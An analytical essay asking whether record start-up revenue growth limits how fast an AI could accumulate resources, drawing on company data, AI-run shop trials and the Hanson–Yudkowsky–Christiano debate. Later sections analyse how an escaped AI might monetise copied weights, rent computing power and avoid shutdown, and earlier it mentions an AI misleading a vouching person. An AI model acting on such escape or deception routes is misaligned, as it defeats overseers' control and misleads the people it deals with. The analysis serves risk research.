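Money from investors belongs to the company, and its directors decide how to use it. Investors who put in a large sum usually want regular accounts and often a seat on the board or a veto over major decisions. For example, four investors joined Wiz's board when it announced its first $100 million from investors. Founders who spent this money on an unrelated project would risk losing their jobs and being sued.

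Popular companies can negotiate better terms. The front page of Anthropic's prospectus describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. A company belonging to the founders holds this share. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold shares with almost no voting rights.

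Anthropic's founders can therefore influence how the company uses more than $100 billion without owning most of it. Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. But they have to work through a board with legal duties and publish accounts that investors can challenge in court.

Shares give a company and its owners less freedom than cash of the same value. They have to find buyers for the shares or a lender that accepts them as security, and selling a large stake at once can push the price down. The price also depends on investors' expectations. OpenAI plans to rely on investors for years. Sacra reports that it projected spending $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030. By November 2026, it was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

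## What the companies relied on: staff, reputation, legal identity and capital

The eight companies could draw on four resources while they grew: staff, reputation, a legal identity and investors' money. The table describes each company at the start of its fastest growth, which was the beginning of the pandemic for Zoom and the launch of ChatGPT for OpenAI. "Owned" means the company had the resource itself, "rented" means other firms supplied most of it for a fee or a share of sales, and "weak" means the company had some of it but not enough to rely on.

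| Company | Staff | Reputation | Legal identity | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| Zoom | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| OpenAI | Owned | Weak | Owned | Owned |
| Anthropic | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| Cursor | Owned | Weak | Owned | Owned |
| Lovable | Owned | Weak | Owned | Owned |
| Medvi | Rented | Absent | Rented | Rented |
| Binance | Owned | Owned | Weak | Owned |

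A reader could dispute several of these marks. Cursor and Lovable count as having their own staff because their own employees built and sold the product, but neither product would have worked without models that other companies had trained.

Reputation is the hardest column to judge. OpenAI had sold its models to developers since 2020, but most people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks had probably never used an OpenAI product. Lovable's founder had a large GitHub following, but it had produced very little revenue. Anthropic's reputation might also count as weak, since few buyers had probably heard of it in early 2023. But investors had put $124 million into the company before it sold anything, and an unknown team would have struggled to raise that much.

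Medvi had its own registered company, but other firms held the medical and pharmacy licences its sales depended on, so its legal identity counts as rented. Binance still had a legal identity, though a weak one, because courts could name its founder.

Capital from investors counts as owned, although OpenAI is a borderline case because Microsoft had a right to most of its profits. Medvi's capital counts as rented because its partners had already paid for premises, staff and some of the advertising.

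### What replaced a missing ingredient

All of these companies needed people to do the work in order to grow fast, but the people didn't have to be employees. Medvi contracted out almost all its labour and paid a large part of each sale for it. Software can also keep the number of people low. Lovable reached $30 million in annual recurring revenue with 18 employees, and the exchange Hyperliquid had a core team of 11.

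OpenAI, Cursor and Lovable made up for a weak reputation by letting people try the product for free and then charging a small monthly fee, so new customers risked very little. The companies had to pay for free users' computing power, and Cursor also lost money on its heaviest subscribers. Medvi instead used misleading marketing, which drew a warning from the FDA.

Binance had no fixed legal base. Its famous founder and its use of cryptocurrency made up for this, but operating that way cost it a $4.3 billion settlement six years after it was founded.

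Capital seems easier to do without than staff, reputation or legal identity, except for companies that run a large free service or sell at a loss. Midjourney and Surge AI grew without outside investors, and Lovable needed very little of its investors' money at first.

Most of these substitutes depended on another of the four ingredients. Medvi could rent staff because it was a legal company that could sign contracts, and Cursor could sell below cost because it had investors. None of the eight companies had to replace all four at once with nothing to offer in exchange.

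### Present but perhaps not necessary

Eight successes alone can't show which of the things those companies had were necessary for their growth. Suppose 10,000 start-ups open, all but ten of them registered as companies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing very fast whether or not it is registered. On average, about ten registered start-ups and 0.01 unregistered ones will grow very fast. A list of the successes would almost certainly contain only registered companies, even though registration made no difference.

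Testing whether a factor matters requires comparing attempts with and without it, including the failures. The record contains hardly any attempts by sellers with no legal identity or no human staff, so their absence from the fastest-growing companies is weak evidence that they can't grow that fast.

Binance grew fast without a fixed legal home and Midjourney did so without investors, so fast growth doesn't always require either. But these exceptions are a guide only to similar conditions. Binance, for example, had customers who could pay without a bank.

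### What an AI could supply, buy or get from a person

An AI could do much of the staff's work. It can write code, answer customers, design advertisements, and run more copies of itself when there is more to do. It would have to pay people for physical work and work that requires a licence. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a website, RentAHuman, through which AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

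An AI with money could buy computing power, web hosting and advertising, but a good reputation takes longer to get because customers need time to see whether a seller delivers. The AI could gain trust sooner if a reputable person or company vouched for it, either knowingly or because the AI had misled them about who they were dealing with.

Of the things these companies relied on, legal identity is the hardest for an AI to supply. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor and normally hold its developers or operators liable. An agent also can't identify itself to a bank as a natural person. A few services already accept cryptocurrency for computing and access to AI models, but paying that way doesn't give the agent's own customers anyone to sue.

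Some financial firms now offer accounts that an AI can operate. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, announces that customers of the firm Meow can have an agent open a business account, issue cards and send money. The agent presumably acts for a business that somebody already owns, since the title refers to "your business". An AI could do the banking through such a service, but it would still need an owner who either agreed to lend the business's name or didn't know what the account was for.

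*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers whether the law should give agents limited legal personality, so that courts could fine them and seize their funds. It warns that people might then use an agent to escape liability for harm they caused.

### AI agents that have run shops

Several companies have let AI agents run real businesses, and a human-run company usually supplied the legal identity and starting money. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, took part in all the trials in the table.

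| Trial | Design | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month | Lost money | Restocking and wholesale supply |
| Second phase, 2025 | Newer Claude models with better tools, in three cities | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Approving purchases, deliveries, fixing mistakes |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | A Claude agent with $100,000 | $60,000 left in September | Lease, shop workers, advice |
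| Café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | A Gemini agent with $21,000 | Still unprofitable in November | Baristas |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, from 30 November 2026 | Three models ran 15 online businesses with $1,000 each | All 15 lost money in 77 hours | None during the trial |

The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work. Claudius was good at finding suppliers but poor at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave away discount codes and sold metal cubes at a loss.

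Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what its stock had cost. A second agent acted as chief executive, but it approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic still required Claudius to check with a human before paying for anything. Claudius and the other agent were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law had banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic would have been responsible for such agreements, so its staff had a reason to watch closely, while an AI acting alone would have nobody to correct it.

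None of this produced much money. A message during the second phase reported revenue of $2,649 so far, against a quarterly target of $15,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the firm's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. Its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in the post *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing but that novelty would bring each customer in only once. Five months after the opening, the shop was nearly empty on a sunny afternoon and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to reports quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop had used up $40,000, about $8,000 a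 month.

Luna hired its workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna told Sherwood News that it had a board of advisers at Andon Labs. But one of the shop's clerks said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy until somebody reminded it.

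The Stockholm café had similar problems. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about its first month, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, some of it on set-up. Set-up costs can't explain the later results. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as customers spent.

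Shops and cafés are hard for people to run too, and they give an AI little chance to use its speed. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a better test because the agents chose their own online businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, three of the strongest models available, each started five businesses. Each business received a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and the ability to start more agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

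Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. Santa Picked Up, one of the 15 businesses, made four sales and lost $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503.

These agents had money and working bank accounts, so a lack of capital or legal identity can't explain the losses. They had no reputation and very little time to build one. Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, and Lovable's code had been public for 17 months before its successful relaunch. The rules also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The trial is good evidence that today's agents can't reliably make a profit from $1,000 within days, but we can learn little from it about what they could do in a year.

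### Selling finished work

Agents do much better when someone else finds the customer and describes the job. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often an agent can complete a real freelance project, such as a product animation, floor plan, data analysis or web app. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, or an average of $600 per project.

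The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. Its score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in July 2026. By November, the record was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

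The tests give agents plenty of time and computing power. In the July round, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work so that the first could correct it. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

These figures allow a rough estimate of profit. If clients paid only for work as good as a professional's, and an agent did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn an average of $95 per attempt (15.8% of $600), which is less than its $150 budget, so it could easily lose money. Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would earn an average of $248, leaving about $98 if it also spent $150. Freelance work may therefore have gone from a probable loss to a probable profit within a few months, not counting the cost of finding clients.

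The index does not test whether an AI can find clients. Brand and Burnham (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026) argue that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job from start to finish, because the projects are well defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to win the work, clear up vague instructions and get paid.

Agents also have trouble telling whether their work is good enough to send. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed about 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. An agent that sent such work to real clients would soon get bad reviews.

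*Self-Sovereign Agent* expresses the test for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

where E[R] is the revenue the agent expects over some period, and the costs are for running the model, using other software, renting machines, making payments and repeating failed work. The paper finds little evidence that agents can meet this condition for long. In one of its few examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or ten cents per post. The paper also cites a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. If the blogging agent had run non-stop at that price, it would have spent $168 on the model and had $32 left for everything else.

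The paper's highest-earning example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The BBC called it a "crypto millionaire" in a headline. Most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, tokens whose value comes mainly from online attention, so their income is closer to speculation than to trade.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent doesn't need to be good at every kind of business, because one profitable niche could cover its costs. Earning as much as the record-holding companies would take far more. At $600 per project, an AI with Fable 5.2's success rate would have to attempt about 400,000 projects a year to bring in $100 million. It would need that many clients willing to hire it, and an account they could pay into.

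## Whether the record sets an upper limit for an AI

The record of company growth would set an upper limit for an AI only if all four premises behind the inference were true, and at least two are false. So the record can't be a firm limit, but it could still be a useful guide to how fast an AI could earn money from lawful trade.

### Testing the four premises

The first premise is that the companies had conditions at least as good as the AI would have. The companies had staff, reputation, legal identity and capital. Today's AI agents do badly even when someone gives them money and a bank account, and all 15 online businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money.

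But the premise also requires that nothing makes up for what the AI lacks. An AI can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, and can run more copies of itself when there is more work. A commenter in *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a forum discussion, suggests that having no humans in the loop could set an AI apart from an ordinary firm. So the premise seems true of late-2026 agents but may not stay true.

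The second premise, that the sample contains the fastest feasible growth, is false. In March 2025, Fortune's *AI revenue comes in hot but can it stick* called Cursor's rise from nothing to $100 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in one year perhaps the most famous example of fast AI growth. Four months later, Lovable announced that it had reached the same milestone in eight months. In 2017, Binance had probably made more money than either company, in less time.

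The third premise, that revenue is at least as large as retained resources, is true of money a company keeps from its sales. It is false if investors' money also counts, as OpenAI's cash shows. If the argument covered only earned money, the cap would be far below the headline revenue figures, because companies spend most of their revenue on costs. But anyone worried about what an AI could buy would care about all its money, whatever the source.

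The fourth premise, that lawful trade is the fastest route, is also false. Wiz's founders raised $100 million from investors before their company reached $1 million in ARR, and hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance in a day in October 2026. Fraud and speculation can be fast too. An AI might be bad at all of these, but we can't learn that from a record set by lawful businesses.

### Why a record is not a limit

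Suppose n companies have each grown at some speed, and one more company starts. If every ranking of the n + 1 companies by growth speed is equally likely, the new company has a 1/(n + 1) chance of breaking the record. After 10,000 companies, that chance is about 0.01%.

New companies keep starting. If n companies set the existing record and m more start, the probability that at least one of the new ones breaks it is m/(n + m). Another 10,000 companies would have a 50% chance of breaking a record set by the first 10,000, even if nothing about business had changed. The fastest company so far shows only that growth at that speed is possible.

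The same reasoning predicts how often the record should fall. The expected number of new records among the m later companies is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m) ≈ ln((n + m)/n)

After Slack set its record in 2016, Deel, Wiz, Cursor and Lovable each reported a shorter time. If as many companies started after Slack's record as before it, we would expect ln 2, or about 0.7, new records, and the chance of four or more would be under 1%. We would expect four only if the total number of companies had grown 55-fold. This suggests that fast growth became easier.

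The companies measured their growth from different starting points, which weakens the evidence of a change. If we count from each company's start or first release, Wiz beat Slack, Lovable roughly equalled Wiz, and Deel and Cursor set no record. One or two new records in nine years could easily be chance. Anthropic is better evidence, because its revenue doubled about every three months at sizes where the fastest earlier company took about two years to double.

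The formulas don't show how far a new record will exceed the old one. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a list in which Hanson says that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less. His claim would make huge jumps in the record unlikely after so many start-ups, but it doesn't hold for every distribution. If growth speeds follow a power law, in which extreme cases are fairly common, the typical ratio between the fastest and second-fastest companies stays the same however many companies there are.

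### The case for a firm limit

Nobody seems to have published the claim that the fastest recorded company growth is a firm limit on how fast an AI could gather resources. Hanson came closest, but he was discussing whether one AI project could outgrow the world economy. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades.

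Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video calls. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

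In a 2023 essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson wrote that sudden large advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. The company record fits this fairly well. Lovable's rival Bolt grew about as fast in the same months, and Claude Code overtook Cursor within a year of its release. An AI that found a very profitable product would probably face imitators too.

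Someone defending a firm limit could add that the record is the best result of a huge number of attempts. Founders and investors have strong reasons to grow as fast as they can, so if a company could reach $100 million in annualized revenue within weeks through ordinary trade, one probably would have.

They could also point out that buyers need time, however fast the seller works. Let W be the time a company spends on its own work, B the time it spends waiting for buyers, and s how many times faster an AI does the work. If the two stages don't overlap, the total time is

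T = W/s + B

Suppose a company takes eight months to reach $100 million, with four months of work and four months of waiting. An AI that works ten times as fast would take 4.4 months, and an infinitely fast one would still take four. If the wait doubled because buyers were slower to trust an unknown seller, the first AI would take 8.4 months, slightly longer than the human company.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could do in a day what took a company a year. But the limit then depends on how much time buyers need, which varies enormously, as the sudden demand for Zoom and for Innova's tests showed.

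### The case for a rough benchmark

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, held the view that best fits this reading. In an online discussion with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected AI's usefulness to grow fairly smoothly, because people spend heavily on anything valuable and leave few easy gains for a newcomer to find.

He said he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than the research cost, though a return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked. He argued that if an AI that had barely mattered before could suddenly end the world, then products earning $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly.

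OpenAI and Anthropic both took years to reach tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and outsiders could see the growth coming. OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. In Christiano's view, past growth is a sensible first estimate of how fast a new AI business will grow, and anyone predicting much faster growth should explain what would make it possible.

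He wasn't certain that growth would be smooth. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a related discussion, he had put the probability of a fast takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities) at about 30%.

One of Christiano's rough forecasts also turned out too low. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million at the end of 2021, it would have reached $80 million at the end of 2024. By then GitHub Copilot, which Codex had powered, was bringing in an estimated $400 million a year.

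Even people who expected very fast AI progress have underestimated how quickly revenue would grow. baybar 1, a forum user, points out that the scenario *AI 2027* predicted the leading AI company would reach $44 billion of ARR between September 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic announced $47 billion in May 2026. A benchmark based on past growth therefore needs a wide margin for error and frequent updates.

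The history of technology suggests how often steady trends break. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a study of 38 trends in which the research group AI Impacts found ten jumps, each equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ten out of 38 is too high as a general rate. A commenter who tried to correct for this arrived at 24%, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for a figure perhaps as low as 5% for AI. These figures don't cover company revenue, but if even 5% of trends break, a past trend can't be treated as an upper limit.

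### The case for no limit

Yudkowsky argued that a technology's effects can jump even when the technology improves gradually. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency had handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. If steady improvement always produced steady growth in value, such predecessors should be easy to name.

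Christiano summarised Yudkowsky as expecting regulation and slow institutions to stop a new AI model from suddenly earning a lot, even if the same model could end the world. Yudkowsky agreed with this summary, and did not predict that an AI would break revenue records. He added that the first truly dangerous system might work differently from earlier systems that made money.

On his view, an AI could become extremely powerful without ever earning much, so company revenue would be the wrong thing to measure. But he said that if he had to bet on a large jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product such as Codex, and coding tools did later produce some of the fastest growth on record.

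Neither of them made a detailed case that an AI could outgrow the record-holders through lawful trade. The best case would probably start with the number of businesses one AI could run. The fastest-growing AI companies among Stripe's customers typically reached $1 million of annualised revenue 11 months after their first sale. An AI that ran 100 businesses that each grew at that pace would have $100 million of annualised revenue after 11 months, without any of them coming near a record.

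Human companies have trouble managing so many businesses at once, partly because much of the knowledge they need is in the heads of the people who do the work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could reduce this problem by writing down that knowledge and processing far more information than people can. An AI might therefore be able to run a large group of businesses centrally.

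Making many attempts also raises the chance of one great success. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing very fast, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will. At $1,000 each, the attempts would cost $1 million. However, copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts would not be independent and the true chance could be much lower.

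Running more businesses multiplies the average result, which includes the failures. In Andon Labs' trial, GPT-6.2 Astra lost an average of $89 per business, so 1,000 similar businesses would lose about $89,000. The businesses would also need registrations and payment accounts, and might compete with each other for customers. The average attempt is therefore a better guide than the fastest company to whether an AI could get rich this way.

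A small improvement in that average could matter a great deal. Many of the jumps that AI Impacts found happened when a technology passed a threshold. Aircraft had been improving for years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, and the first to do so was much faster than the fastest ships. Similarly, an AI would have no reason to start more businesses if they lost a little money on average, but once they made a little, it could reinvest the profit and keep expanding until it ran out of good opportunities.

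AI agents may be close to this threshold in freelance work, where the best can now probably earn more than they cost to run if someone else finds the clients. Every company in the record grew before such agents existed or while they were new, so the record can't show what they make possible.

### What an escaped AI would be worth

According to a 2021 argument, an escaped AI would not start with nothing, because its weights would be a large part of what makes its developer valuable. In its analogy, an employee leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and knowledge of its trading strategies. The $100 million is only 0.01% of the fund's money, but another fund might pay a great deal for the strategies. If the strategies are counted, the employee may have taken closer to 10% of the fund's value.

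The argument then estimates what a rival company would pay for a copied model. Suppose the model cost $1 trillion to train, and that being its only seller is worth one to three times as much. A second seller halves the total profit and wins 10% to 50% of the market. The model is then worth this much to the rival:

- at the low end, $1 trillion × 1/2 × 10% = $50 billion;
- at the high end, $3 trillion × 1/2 × 50% = $750 billion.

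The original gives a high end of $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving. Either way, the figures depend on a hypothetical model that costs far more than today's.

Assuming that half the profit remains is probably too generous. Two companies that sell the same model can keep undercutting each other until hardly any profit is left. If 5% of the original profit remained instead of 50%, the range would be $5 billion to $75 billion.

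The AI would also have trouble collecting the money. A buyer might take the weights without paying, and the AI couldn't go to court over the unpaid bill. The buyer also couldn't be sure that the AI hadn't sold other copies, and the developer could sue a rival that used the weights. Selling them wouldn't be lawful trade, so a large payment would count against the fourth premise rather than show that an AI could build a business quickly.

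If the AI sold its own work instead, it would compete with a developer that still had the original weights, along with computing power, customers and legal rights. OpenAI's annualized revenue has been about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. At that ratio, an AI would need about 10 megawatts to earn $100 million a year. OpenAI had 190 times that capacity in 2025. The AI might need somewhat less, because OpenAI uses much of its capacity for research, but it would still have to find someone willing to rent it thousands of powerful chips.

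The AI would also find it hard to win the developer's customers. Many companies have already vetted Anthropic and built its models into their products, so they would have little reason to switch to an anonymous seller of the same model unless that seller charged much less. And the developer could ask hosting companies to shut the AI down.

The copied weights would also lose value as newer models came out, so an escaped AI would have to improve itself or earn most of its money soon after escaping.

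Still, under the 2021 argument, an escaped AI would have an advantage that none of the eight companies had. It would get the results of research and development for free, and such work made up more than half of OpenAI's operating costs in 2025. Unlike Cursor and Lovable, it would also not have to pay a model supplier. This weakens the first premise, because an AI could be worse off than a start-up in most ways and still begin with a far better product. How much it could earn from that product would depend on getting computing power and buyers.

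### Small sums and large sums

An AI that starts with $1,000 needs only about ten doublings to reach $1 million. A seller this small won't run out of customers or computing power. Lovable's ARR passed $1 million eight days after its relaunch, so the months it then took to reach $100 million are weak evidence of how soon an AI could make its first million. It matters more whether the AI can sell anything at a profit.

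Christiano also found sudden jumps more surprising in large industries than in small ones. He would not be very surprised if people were spending $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. But he would be surprised if an industry that spent $10 trillion a year on research went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in revenue within one year. Large industries have already attracted many people looking for improvements, so one newcomer is less likely to find a huge gain that everyone else has missed.

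Once revenue is large, the size of the economy also limits its growth. You and Bye report that revenue from generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. If it doubled every three months, as Anthropic's revenue did for a while, it would take two and a half years. Such growth must eventually slow unless AI makes the economy much larger.

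The record isn't a firm limit at large sizes either, since Anthropic has grown much faster than any earlier company of its size. But an AI without legal standing would find it far harder to copy Anthropic's growth than to earn its own first million dollars. To earn $10 billion a year at OpenAI's ratio of revenue to computing power, it would need about a gigawatt of capacity, and suppliers would want to know who would pay for it.
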